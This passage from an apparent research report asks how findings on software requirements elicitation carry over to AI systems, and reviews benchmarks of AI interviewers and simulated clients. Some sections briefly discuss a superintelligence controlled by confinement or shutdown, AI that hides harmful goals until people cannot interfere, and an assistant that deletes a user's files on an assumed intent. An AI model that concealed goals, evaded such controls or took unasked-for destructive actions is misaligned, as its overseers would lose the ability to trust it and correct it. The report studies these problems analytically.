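Many engineers believe that a mistake in the requirements costs far more to fix if it is found late. The best-known evidence is a curve in Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, based on large projects of the 1970s at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. On those projects, the cost of fixing a mistake rose about a hundredfold before delivery. The usual explanation is that other work comes to depend on the mistake. Changing one sentence in a specification may mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the user manual.

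Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, traced nearly every citation of this effect to Boehm's book or related work. They could not recheck the original figures because nobody had published the individual data points. A later NASA report had listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples. Menzies and colleagues did find a few later reports of steep increases in real projects, including five at NASA.

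They then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time in minutes. The table shows how long it took to deal with a mistake made in the requirements phase.

| When the team removed the mistake | Median time | Time for the slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the requirements | 13 minutes | 42 minutes or more |
| Inspection of the code | 13 minutes | 45 minutes or more |
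| Testing of single components | 10 minutes | 40 minutes or more |
| Testing of components together | 33 minutes | 95 minutes or more |
| Testing of the whole system | 24 minutes | 126 minutes or more |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and Menzies and colleagues concluded that delay did not make mistakes consistently or substantially harder to fix. The numbers roughly double or triple in the last two rows, and the times varied so much that a moderate effect could have gone undetected, but an increase of forty or a hundred times would have been obvious.

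The projects were mostly small, with a median of six people and 61 days. Boehm had reported a flatter curve for small projects. All 171 used the same disciplined method of planning and inspection, which the employer of two of the researchers had developed. That method may have kept late fixes easy, though the researchers doubt that it could have removed such a large effect by itself.

The data also stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the old curves already rose steeply before delivery, so the effect should have appeared in their data if it were general. This is a good argument against the early part of Boehm's curve, but it doesn't address the cost of a mistake found once the software is in use. At an earlier series of workshops, participants from Toshiba and IBM had put that cost, for large projects, at more than a hundred times the cost of a mistake found early, but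 didn't provide the data.

The logs also include only what a team recognised as a mistake. If the clinic's programmers had kept such logs, they would have recorded a misspelt button, but they would have recorded the reminders sent to landlines only if somebody had noticed the problem before delivery. For a small project like the clinic's, correcting a known mistake before delivery seems to take fairly little work at any stage. The main danger is a mistake that nobody notices until patients depend on the system.

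### When an AI system can rebuild in minutes

If an AI system could rewrite the clinic's software, tests and manual in ten minutes, the usual explanation for Boehm's curve would mostly stop applying, because it would no longer matter much how many lines of code depend on a sentence in the requirements. Such a system would probably also eliminate much of the 2,405 days that the government project spent on changes. It would probably remove some of the architects' problems too, since it could repair old shortcuts and record the reason for each decision while rebuilding the software.

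Even with faster programming, stakeholders would still need time to agree on what they want. On the government project, a typical change took two days of work when it involved one group of stakeholders and ten days when it involved three or more. Larger changes probably affect more groups, so the extra eight days may not all have been spent reaching agreement.

Correcting software also can't undo what people have already done because of a mistake. If a doctor removes a mole in April because the software didn't show that the patient was taking a blood thinner, and the patient bleeds, correcting the software in May won't help that patient. Some effects occur without anyone acting on the output. An older patient may have given the clinic her daughter's mobile number years ago, and a reminder sent there could reveal an appointment she wanted to keep private. The clinic can stop further messages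 within minutes, but the daughter will already know about the appointment.

Faster programming also doesn't give the manager more time to review versions. If she has two hours a week for the project and needs half an hour to try out a new version properly, she can judge four versions a week, whether the system builds each one in ten minutes or ten seconds. The receptionist also has to relearn the screen whenever it changes. Some results take time to appear however fast the programming is. The clinic has to wait through several weeks of appointments to find out whether fewer patients miss them.

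When software is easy to rebuild, the manager has less reason to settle everything in advance. Leaving some decisions until later is often sensible, especially since people tend to revise what they want after seeing a result. She can find out by trial whether the receptionist prefers a weekly or a daily view, because a bad choice only causes an irritating morning. But the first sign of a mistake in the medication check might be an injured patient, so somebody should ask how information from the hospital's letters gets onto the list before the software approves its first operation.

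## Which findings should carry over to AI

In all the projects and experiments so far, people found out what other people needed. An AI system that can rebuild the clinic's software in ten minutes already makes the research on the cost of late changes less relevant. Whether the other findings still apply depends partly on what goes wrong when people give goals to AI systems, and writers on the subject disagree about that.

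### Superintelligence as a requirements problem

Kaindl and Ferdigg connect the two subjects most directly, in a discussion of *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, someone tells such a system to make as many paperclips as it can, and it turns the whole world into paperclips. King Midas made a similar mistake when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Kaindl and Ferdigg regard both as failures to specify a requirement precisely enough.

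They distinguish between ambiguity and incompleteness in such requests. Formal logic can reduce ambiguity, although someone still has to specify which real objects the symbol for "paperclip" refers to. Incompleteness is harder to fix. Midas's wish that everything he touched turn to gold was clear enough, but it made no exception for food. They see no general solution to incompleteness in current requirements engineering.

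Kaindl and Ferdigg also doubt that a perfect specification would be enough, because a malevolent system might not follow it. So they want people to work out the requirements for a superintelligence before anyone builds one. Some of the controls Bostrom discusses limit what a system can do, for example by confining it or by shutting it down when a test detects dangerous activity. Kaindl and Ferdigg think engineers could write these as ordinary constraints. Other controls shape what the system is motivated to do, and they think existing theory is inadequate for these. Existing methods can divide people's goals into goals for parts of a system, but those goals are fixed during design, whereas a superintelligence would probably form new ones as it ran. Kaindl and Ferdigg call for a theory that covers these new goals and keeps them aligned with people's, but they don't supply one.

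*Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2020) proposes gathering requirements through web questionnaires. The plan is to survey people of different ages, educations and business sectors, draft a specification from their answers, and send it back to the same people for comment. The second round is a good idea, but research on human clients suggests there would still be gaps, because people volunteer some topics and not others. Also, none of the respondents will have lived with a superintelligence, so many would be forming their wishes as they filled in the questionnaire.

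### Measures and thresholds

Berry starts from more ordinary systems, such as image recognition programs. Nobody can write a rule that identifies every image of a stop sign, so nobody can check such a program against a complete description of correct behaviour. He proposes that an AI system's specification should consist of the measures people use to evaluate it, the values they will accept for those measures, and the facts about its setting that justify those values. He would also include any training data.

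Suppose the clinic uses an AI system to read hospital letters and pick out surgical patients who take blood thinners. Of 500 patients, 40 take one. The system flags 60 patients, and 38 of them really do. Berry's three measures would be

recall = 38 ÷ 40 = 95%

precision = 38 ÷ 60 ≈ 63%

summarization = 1 − (60 ÷ 500) = 88%

Recall is the share of the right answers that the system finds, and precision is the share of its answers that are right. Berry uses "summarization" in an unusual sense, to mean the share of the documents that people no longer have to read. A doctor can check 60 records in an afternoon, so the 22 false alarms do little harm, but the two missed patients matter much more. Berry suggests basing thresholds on what human experts achieve on the same task. If doctors who read all 500 letters would have missed only one patient, 95% recall isn't good enough.

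He also describes a medical start-up with several systems that rarely raise false alarms, but none of them finds more than half of the cases. Because the systems mostly find different cases, he recommends running them all and combining the results. This is like sending two analysts to the same client in the favourable case where their findings hardly overlap.

Berry accepts that the final decision takes judgement, for instance when a system narrowly misses one threshold and beats the others. A larger limitation for very capable AI is that his approach relies on human experts to establish the right answers, which they can't do for work beyond their own ability. The approach also doesn't help with needs nobody has thought of, since the manager can set a threshold only for something she knows to measure.

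### Systems that infer what people want

Developers could build systems that work out what people want from other evidence, instead of asking them for a better description. Researchers have modelled this as an *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person has a reward function, a rule that scores every outcome by how good it is for them. The AI system tries to achieve a high score but isn't shown the rule, so it has to learn about it from the person's behaviour. If the receptionist clears the 11:40 slot every time the software fills it, such a system could infer that she values keeping it empty, even if she never explains why.

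*Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone et al., 2026) points out that this model assumes users know their true reward function. The assumption suits the receptionist fairly well but the manager less well, because she hasn't decided how to weigh urgent patients against routine ones, so there is no settled reward function for the system to discover.

AI companies also want their models to look beyond the words of a request. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should first consider what the person is asking for, interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content. Claude should also consider the person's final goals, so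 if it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should mention them but not necessarily fix them. It should also respect "background desiderata", standards that people might not mention even if asked about their goals, such as keeping a program in the same programming language.

These background standards closely resemble the needs clients don't state because they take them for granted. When the clinic manager asks for text reminders, her final goal is to stop wasting slots, and one of her background standards is that patients shouldn't receive messages about each other's appointments.

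Askell and colleagues also set limits on this kind of inference. Claude can object to a user's decision but should respect the user's right to make it. It shouldn't assume too much about what people "really" want, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, though not more often than necessary on simple tasks. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when the ambiguity isn't apparent, as with the baby swing.

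An example in an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) suggests a better test, which is to consider what happens if an assumption is wrong. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI wanted the assistant to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. An assistant might be quite sure that the clinic's phone numbers are all mobiles and still ask, because an older patient with a landline could miss an appointment.

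In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use past conversations, memories and other context to understand someone's preferences.

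In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully live up to the new document. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution. Both documents are therefore evidence of what the companies are aiming for, and their models' behaviour has to be tested separately.

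### Acting before the client has decided

Jo and colleagues argue that most alignment methods assume people already have an intent for the system to uncover, although people often form their intent as they go. This causes a problem when someone gives an AI system a half-formed goal phrased as an instruction. The system makes all the missing decisions itself and returns something that looks finished. They name this problem after the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his chores and falls asleep while it floods the room.

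They attribute this to both users and developers. Users prefer quick results to careful planning, and often don't know what kinds of help they could ask for. Developers train models to give a good answer in one go, and a single text box encourages users to make a single request.

Jo and colleagues describe three kinds of harm and propose a way to measure each. *Premature execution* means carrying out a request before the user has worked out what they want. Its score is

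Σ *e<sub>t</sub>* (1 − *c<sub>t</sub>*) *B<sub>t</sub>*

where, at each step *t* of the conversation, *e* is how firmly the system commits to one way of doing the task, *c* is how clear the user is about what they want, and *B* is how much revision the step causes later. Both *e* and *c* run from 0 to 1. Suppose the manager's clarity is 0.2 when she first describes her problem. If the system immediately builds the whole booking system (*e* = 1) and she then spends ten hours getting it changed, the score is 1 × 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it sketches one screen (*e* = 0.3) and she spends an hour on corrections, the score is 0.3 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.24.

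*False satisfaction* means a result pleases the user at first but serves them badly later. Its score is the drop in the user's satisfaction between the end of the conversation and some later date. If the manager gives the software nine out of ten on delivery and five a month later, the score is four. *Anchoring* means the system's early suggestions have too much influence on what the user ends up with. Its score is a weighted sum of the final product's similarity to each of the system's earlier outputs.

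These measures would need some refinement. A final product may resemble an early suggestion because the suggestion was good, so to detect anchoring, researchers would have to compare people who saw the suggestion with people who didn't. Jo and colleagues also suggest estimating a user's clarity from how specific and unhedged their words are. By that standard, the manager would seem very clear when she wrongly says that the clinic's medication list is complete.

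They want AI systems to work out what kind of task a person is doing and how far they have got, then adapt the help. Early on, a system might ask questions or compare alternatives, and it would write full drafts once the person had made the main decisions. Since questions take time, they propose that a system should minimise

expected cost of a wrong response + λ × cost of asking

where λ is a weight that the developer chooses. A wrong guess about the colour of a button costs less than the interruption, but a wrong guess about the medication list could cost far more. They add that premature execution can do irreversible harm when a system acts in the world, for example by making purchases or sending emails.

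Their direct evidence that current methods don't solve the problem is thin. They tried two research systems on writing, education and personal advice. CollabLLM often delivered polished work before the user had made important decisions, while STaR-GATE tended to ask generic questions that delayed useful help. These were qualitative tests, so they don't show how often ordinary users have such trouble.

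Jo and colleagues also reply to the objection that users could simply learn to write better prompts, arguing that people often don't understand their task well enough to do so. They take more seriously the objection that many users want quick answers and may resent being made to reflect, and they leave open how much reflection to ask for. Learning each user's preferences would help with familiar tasks, but the clinic manager may buy a booking system only once in ten years, so a model would have few of her past choices to learn from.

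### Clients who don't know what to ask

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, worries about clients who couldn't recognise a good answer. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* begins with a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client concludes that this is possible in principle, even though an expert has tried to explain that nobody can draw them.

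Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle whenever people hand over intellectual work they couldn't do themselves. The client may misunderstand the expert without realising it. She may also be unable to tell an expert from someone who is merely confident, and the same difficulty arises when people train an AI system by rewarding answers that sound expert. Worst of all, she may not notice that the work has failed, in which case she can't "see what goes wrong and fix it".

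In his other example, from *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, someone has a future language model design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. It works, and they share the plans online. They never think to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, though the model would have told them that it could. Wentworth concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions. He would rather rely on the designers, who have to think of a question only once instead of every time someone uses the system.

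The scenario requires a model that answers only the question it is asked. A model that followed Anthropic's guidance on mentioning other bugs would probably have mentioned the bomb. One reader of the post proposed going further and having a system help only once it believed the user understood the consequences. Under either approach, the user doesn't have to think of the right question, but still has to judge whether the answer is true.

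Another reader doubted that relying on users must end badly, since accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned how accidents happen. This is a fair point about accidents that people notice and survive, but it is less reassuring when anyone can copy a design before its first accident.

The most important objection to Wentworth is that checking an idea is usually easier than having it. A reader who raised this added that otherwise nobody could persuade others of a correct solution. Who is right probably depends on the flaw, since the clinic manager would spot a missing 11:40 gap far more easily than a breach of the law on patient records. Experiments can test this.

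Wentworth recommends that clients learn more about the subject, and expects even partial knowledge to help. He is less optimistic about better interfaces, because their designers would need to know which mistakes to prevent. Someone running a small clinic might learn more by reading two pages on how booking systems fail before talking to the AI system. That would be easier than learning to program and would probably help more.

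### How far the analogy goes

The findings that depend on a client's memory, vocabulary and attention should carry over best, because replacing a human analyst with an AI system doesn't change the client. Clients and their staff still leave things out, use words differently from one another and have little time for the project.

Findings about analysts are less likely to carry over to AI. The students in the Madrid interviews were hardly experts, so the small gain they got from familiarity is a poor guide to how a system with broad knowledge of medicine, software and law would perform. Such a system might ask much better questions, or it might ask fewer and guess more.

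An AI system also doesn't tire of asking. This matters more with everyone else than with the manager, who will lose patience long before ten hours are up. A small firm can't afford to interview the nurse, all four doctors and fifty patients for one clinic, but an AI system could do so cheaply. It could also build trial versions for almost nothing, which should help people whose goals are still forming, if they have time to look at them.

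The comparison between human analysts and AI is weakest if the AI has goals of its own. Human analysts have their own interests too, like the consultants who reuse an old project to get paid sooner. But Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate the aim of making AI reliably do what people ask from the aim of avoiding AI that pursues harmful goals and hides them until people can no longer interfere. Progress on the first can set back the second. For example, reducing a model's factual errors makes it more useful, but also more dangerous if it is concealing its goals. Research on human analysts mostly bears on the first aim. None of the interview experiments included an analyst who deceived a client for months, so they can't show whether a client would notice.

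AI systems may also repeat the same mistake at many clinics. Suppose human analysts forget to ask about landlines on 30% of projects. If 1,000 clinics each hire a different analyst, about 300 will get faulty reminders, and someone may notice that the other 700 are doing better. If all 1,000 instead use the same AI system, which has a 30% chance of being the kind that always forgets, the expected number of clinics with faulty reminders is still 300. But the actual number will be either zero or 1,000, and if it is 1,000, there are no better clinics to compare with. Real AI systems vary from one conversation to the next, so their results would fall between these cases. Once somebody finds a shared mistake, though, the developer may be able to correct it for everyone.

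### Six predictions

The following predictions are this report's own inferences from research on human clients and analysts. They concern AI systems that are not trying to deceive the people they work for.

1. In an open conversation, people will leave out much of what they need, and the AI system will not ask about all of it. The omissions will mostly concern things far from the main topic. This rests on the Madrid interviews, where the average report covered less than half of the list and analysts tended to notice the same central items. It would count against the prediction if AI interviewers, without seeing the list, regularly recovered more than four-fifths of it from people who answered only what they were asked.

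2. Giving an AI system a good set of prepared questions will improve coverage more than replacing it with a somewhat more capable model. This rests on the budgeting experiment, where students with prepared questions beat practitioners without them. However, those questions contained knowledge of the field, and a strong model might be able to write an equally good list for itself. The prediction would fail if the better model did as well in an open conversation as the weaker one did with the list.

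3. As models learn more, they will miss fewer needs that follow from general knowledge, but they will improve much less on local facts. A model may always remember to ask about blood thinners and still not find out about the tray of letters. This follows from the role of domain assumptions in Zave and Jackson's formula, and has less experimental support than the other predictions. If newer models became just as much better at uncovering local facts, without access to more records or people, the prediction would be wrong.

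4. People who see an AI system's suggestion before they have stated their own view will move towards it, and some will later think it was their own idea. Appan and Browne's misinformation experiment supports this for facts that people had learned from experience. Extending it to preferences is more speculative. Researchers could test both by randomly deciding who writes down their view first. If the order made no difference to what people finally asked for or to the accuracy of the facts they gave, this would count against the prediction.

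5. Even after careful questioning, people will change what they ask for once they see a result, especially where they have to trade one thing against another. This rests on the government project, where many changes surfaced only when users tested the finished system, though earlier questions might have caught some of them. The prediction would be in trouble if people who had answered thorough questions asked for almost no changes of substance after using the product.

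6. People will catch flaws that they can see while using a product, but will often approve work whose flaws only a specialist would recognise. Giving them more time to review it will help only a little. The closest precedent is the testing of Voyager and Galileo, where running the software exposed mistaken requirements. But the engineers who found them were specialists, so the prediction also relies on Wentworth's argument about clients who can't recognise expertise. It would count against the prediction if non-experts, working without specialist help, found deliberately planted flaws of this kind about as often as specialists did.

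## Tests of AI systems that interview clients

Since 2025, researchers have tested AI systems as interviewers, which makes it possible to check some of these predictions. Most tests resemble the Madrid experiments, except that an AI system often plays the client as well.

Suppose researchers write down six things the clinic manager wants from a booking website and give the list to an AI system that plays her. The model under test starts with only her opening request, "I want a website where patients can book appointments", and asks questions until it judges that it has enough information. If its questions bring out two of the six items, it scores 33%. Because the manager is simulated, researchers can run hundreds of interviews and test every model with the same client.

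### Seven models and 101 websites

*REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind, built from descriptions of 101 websites, including online shops, dashboards and job boards. Three doctoral students turned each description into a full list of requirements. For each site, they then wrote a short opening request, about 22 words on average, that kept the main functions and left out the details. Anything on the full list that the request omitted became a hidden requirement. The 632 hidden requirements, about six per site, concerned interaction (such as how a search works), content (what a page displays) or style (layout and appearance).

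At each turn, for up to 20 turns, the model either asks one question or ends the interview. An AI judge decides whether the question concerns a requirement that is still hidden. If it does, the simulated client reveals only that requirement, in a sentence or two. If it doesn't, the client politely replies that it doesn't care about that. The main score, recovery, measures how fully the interview uncovers the hidden requirements.

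A second score gives successful questions more points the earlier they come. A successful question at turn *i* earns 1 ÷ log<sub>2</sub>(*i* + 1) points, which is 1 point at turn 1, 1/2 at turn 3 and 1/3 at turn 7. The score is the total divided by the highest possible total for an interview of that length.

The table shows how the models did when they asked questions without first writing out their reasoning.

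| Model | Average turns | All hidden requirements | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 48% | 46% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 31% | 23% | under 1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 21% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 20% | 19% | under 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 12% | 16% | under 1% |
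| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 8% | 12% | under 1% |

The best model recovered less than a third of the hidden requirements, and no model found out much about how the client wanted the site to look. Several models stopped very early. GLM-4.7 took fewer than four turns on average, and the judge credits each question with at most one requirement, so even perfect questions would have recovered only about 60%. GPT-5.2 used nearly all its turns but found only 13%. When models reasoned before each question, they found requirements earlier but often ended the interview sooner, and DeepSeek's recovery fell from 32% to 19%.

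Jin and colleagues also report that 51% of Claude Opus 4.5's probing questions brought out at least one hidden requirement, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. With about six questions per interview and six requirements per site, the model would have recovered at least 40% of the requirements, not 8%. The 51% seems to come from only some of the interviews, which may explain part of the gap. The exact scores and the ranking of the models therefore deserve some caution.

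### When students play the client

An older model, GPT-4o, did much better with human clients. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had it conduct 33 interviews with students. Each student read a description of a hair and nail salon or a chain of ski resorts and answered as a stakeholder in the business. The researchers had listed eight requirements for the salon and 12 for the resorts. With a three-sentence prompt that told it to "bombard the stakeholder with questions", GPT-4o fully recovered 61% of the requirements and partly recovered another 13%. A long prompt with detailed interview guidelines did no better.

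This looks good next to the 42% that human analysts averaged on the recycling plant, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the Madrid list had 51 items, many of them small. Korn and colleagues compared their system's interviews with 18 earlier ones by trained students, and reviewers noticed about as many common interviewing mistakes in both. The comparison didn't cover how many requirements the students found.

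The students also gave less complete answers than the simulated clients. One, asked which software the resorts already used, said they would have to check with their team. Another, asked to describe how a customer would make a booking, wasn't sure and asked for help, so the model wrote out the steps. This may help a client who hasn't thought about the matter, but the steps came from the model rather than the client. About 15% of the questions under the short prompt introduced something the client hadn't mentioned, such as a loyalty programme. Korn and colleagues noticed that such suggestions occasionally changed the direction of the conversation, so they thought the plainer questions under the long prompt might suit elicitation better.

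Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, looked at individual questions instead of whole interviews. They recorded 14 interviews about how people choose apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics, then asked GPT-4o what the interviewer should say next at various points. Human ratings of relevance, clarity and informativeness did not differ significantly between GPT-4o's questions and the trained interviewers'.

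In a second experiment, GPT-4o and a human analyst each wrote questions designed to avoid a particular mistake, such as using jargon or failing to ask about an unstated assumption. Raters thought GPT-4o's question avoided the mistake better in 87 of 128 pairs (68%). But only one analyst wrote the human questions, and nobody asked the interviewees either set, so the ratings don't show whether the questions would have drawn out useful answers.

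### What a checklist adds

*From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests these prompts on the 101 simulated clients and compares them with OntoAgent, an interviewer that works from a checklist. To build the checklist, a language model reads other website descriptions and sorts their requirements into a tree with three levels. The top level has three headings that experts supplied, the next has topics such as search or login, and the lowest has details to ask about, such as how users can filter search results.

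OntoAgent first ranks the branches by how relevant they seem to the client's opening request. After each answer it reconsiders what to ask next. If the client says the site needs no login, for example, it drops every question about logins. Once the program has chosen an item, a language model phrases it to fit the conversation.

| Interviewer | All hidden requirements | Interaction | Content | Style |
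|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free questioning | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| Korn and colleagues' long prompt | 38% | 56% | 50% | 5% |
| Korn and colleagues' short prompt | 39% | 59% | 51% | 9% |
| Prompt about common mistakes, after Shen and colleagues | 52% | 70% | 65% | 17% |
| OntoAgent | 69% | 74% | 64% | 55% |

Three sentences of better prompting tripled recovery without any checklist, so the low scores in the first test partly reflect how the researchers instructed the models. The 13% for free questioning is labelled GPT-5.1 but matches the earlier figure for GPT-5.2, so the comparison may mix two versions. OntoAgent beat the best prompt almost entirely on style and did very slightly worse on content.

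When Jin and colleagues added OntoAgent's parts one at a time, the checklist alone raised recovery from 13% to 41%. Ranking the branches at the start raised it to 58%, and the remaining parts raised it to 69%. The choice of model mattered much less with a checklist. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 8% to 63%. DeepSeek V3.2, the best model when asking questions freely, rose from 32% to 55%, the lowest score of the models tested with OntoAgent.

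This fits the prediction that prepared questions help more than a somewhat better model does. Browne and Rogich's best prompts didn't significantly widen the range of requirements, but here the checklist led the interviewer to a subject it had almost entirely ignored.

However, the checklist had a considerable advantage because its three top headings, interaction, content and style, are also the categories the test uses for scoring. The descriptions used to build it also came from the same collection as the test, although from a separate part. The result shows that a list helps when it closely matches what clients will want, as it did in the budgeting experiment, but a clinic manager's needs may not match any list so well. In a small follow-up with the salon and ski scenarios, six students rated OntoAgent's effectiveness at 5.9 out of 7, against 5.1 for the next best interviewer, but the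 study didn't count the requirements recovered.

Even with a checklist built from three times as many descriptions, OntoAgent recovered only 73%. That is still below the 80% that would count against the prediction that AI interviewers will miss much of what clients need.

### Finding needs in real interviews

Researchers have also used AI to look for requirements in interviews that people have already conducted. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) tested LENS, a system that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 12 interviews about actual work at the cybersecurity company eSentire. Each interview lasted about an hour. LENS first lists the requirements that people stated outright in the transcripts. It then combines what they said about their work with a description of the company's software to suggest requirements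 they didn't state.

For the stated requirements, the researchers compared LENS's list with one they had made themselves and checked with experts. Recall was 100%, so LENS missed nothing on their list. Precision was 73%, which implies that about 16 of its 22 items were correct. The F1-score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.73 × 1 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 84.4%

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a system can't get a good score by listing everything anyone mentioned. But 84.4% was the best result from four settings of the model's temperature, which controls how much its output varies. The other three settings scored between 56.5% and 78.0%, and the researchers had no new interviews to test the best setting on.

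Two-thirds of the false items came from remarks about manual work. Someone would mention that reviewing performance data by hand took a long time, and LENS, contrary to its instructions, would record a request to automate it. A clinic receptionist who says she spends half the morning on the phone may be complaining, or she may be explaining how she knows which patients are worried.

LENS also suggested 104 unstated requirements. Two experts at the company rated how much time each would save, and on average they expected 75% to save a moderate or large amount. They often found the suggestions new but agreed only moderately about which ones would help.

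A suggestion can save time without being something the client needs. One of LENS's ideas was to transcribe recordings of analysts' calls and check the calls' quality automatically, so that team leads would spend less time listening. A team lead might welcome this, but she might also listen to the calls to learn which analysts need help, and the analysts might not want software to grade them. Asking an expert about time saved doesn't show whether the team lead or the analysts would want the change. Sivakumar and colleagues treat the suggestions as starting points for another conversation, and say that their definition of an unstated requirement should also consider whether the people affected would accept it. There was also no list of these people's actual unstated needs, so the 75% doesn't show how many LENS missed.

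### Asking more and inventing more

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) uses a test that penalises invented needs. The clients want a robot to solve planning puzzles but have told it only some of their goals. In one puzzle, a person wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and block 2 in the robot's hand, but mentions only the first goal. The model being tested receives this goal and the steps the person expects the robot to take, some of which rest on false beliefs about where things are. It has to name every goal, and it gets no credit for the puzzle if it adds one the person doesn't have.

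None of the models asked a question unless the researchers told it to. This is weak evidence about whether they would question a clinic manager, because the prompt directly asked them to name the goals. When the researchers told the models to ask questions and had another model answer for the person, the results depended on the puzzle. Gemma-4-26B rose from 13% to 42% fully correct on the block puzzles, while Qwen3.5-27B fell from 52% to 37% on puzzles about planetary rovers.

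Asking questions also led the models to invent more goals. The share of answers containing a goal the person didn't have rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. The simulated person may have caused some of these errors, since it sometimes gave false information and at least once claimed that an incomplete list of goals was complete. A real client might do the same. The models were fairly small, and the puzzles were very different from an interview about software, but the result suggests that more conversation can make a model's picture of the client both fuller and less accurate.

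### Training models to ask

If models seldom ask questions unprompted, developers can train them to do so. Ordinary training mostly rewards a model for a good single answer. CollabLLM and STaR-GATE, the two systems that Jo and colleagues tried, use methods that reward a reply based on how the rest of the conversation goes. Another language model typically plays the user in those later turns. A question that delays the answer can then receive a higher reward than an immediate answer if the user ends up with a better result.

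Jo and colleagues wrote their own test cases and judged the replies themselves, trying each request with and without background about the user. In one case, a children's author asked for help improving a paragraph about a girl who practises football alone. STaR-GATE asked about the user's "background, preferences, interests, or social life". In another, a student kept putting off their maths homework. CollabLLM sensibly asked what was making them lose focus, but when it was also told that the student was depressed and overworked, it skipped the question and recommended familiar productivity techniques.

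The background gave CollabLLM more to say but didn't explain why the student kept stopping. An AI system at the clinic could have a similar problem if it had access to years of records and so didn't ask the receptionist anything. What a model learns in training also depends on the simulated user. If that user had a fixed goal, the model would learn to extract the goal, but not how to help someone who hasn't formed one yet.

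### What simulated clients leave out

The website tests also treat every need as a latent intent, because each hidden list is fixed before the interview starts. This seems least realistic for style, where the models did worst and uncovered almost no preferences through conversation. Many people can't say how they want a page laid out until they see one, so an AI system that can build a trial page in minutes may do better to show it than to ask. The poor results on style therefore show a real gap, but trial pages may make it easy to close.

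Simulated clients are also easier to interview than most real clients. Those in the website test don't forget things or refer questions to colleagues, and they don't give wrong answers in good faith, as the clinic manager did when she said the medication list was complete. Their lists also don't contain much like the tray of hospital letters, because they describe features of a website and not the client's workplace. So these tests provide little evidence about whether AI systems will uncover local facts.

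Jin and colleagues checked their simulated client against people, using 33 interviews with 555 questions. The simulated client and the people agreed fairly well about when to reveal a requirement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But the simulated client had been told which questions were relevant, which made its task easier. The interviews also match those of Korn and colleagues in number and in the split between salon and ski resort interviews, so the "real users" were probably students playing clients. If so, the check doesn't show how well the model imitates real clients.

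The list also limits which questions count as good. If a model asks whether a patient's daughter should be able to book for him, and the list doesn't cover that, the simulated client replies that it doesn't care, though the real manager might have been grateful for the question. This would matter more if developers used the scores for training, as Jin and colleagues suggest, because a model would learn not to ask about anything the list writers had overlooked.

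A model loses no points on the main score, recovery, for requirements it invents. Suppose a client has ten hidden requirements, and an interviewer writes a specification with seven of them and seven invented ones. Recovery would be 70%, but precision would be only 50% and F1 about 58%. The client would have to notice and remove half of what the interviewer wrote.

The seven models in the first website test came out between July 2025 and January 2026, and OntoAgent's tests used models of the same generation. Developers have since released much stronger models, and these results don't show how well the newer ones would interview. A stronger model might write its own good checklist before asking the first question, which would remove much of OntoAgent's advantage. To test that fairly, researchers would need clients whose needs didn't come from the material used to build OntoAgent's checklist.

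## Studies of people giving instructions to AI

The simulated clients in the website tests had a list of what they wanted before the first question. Researchers have also studied real people, who have no such list, in experiments and through records of their everyday work with AI systems.

### Writing for a colleague and writing for an AI system

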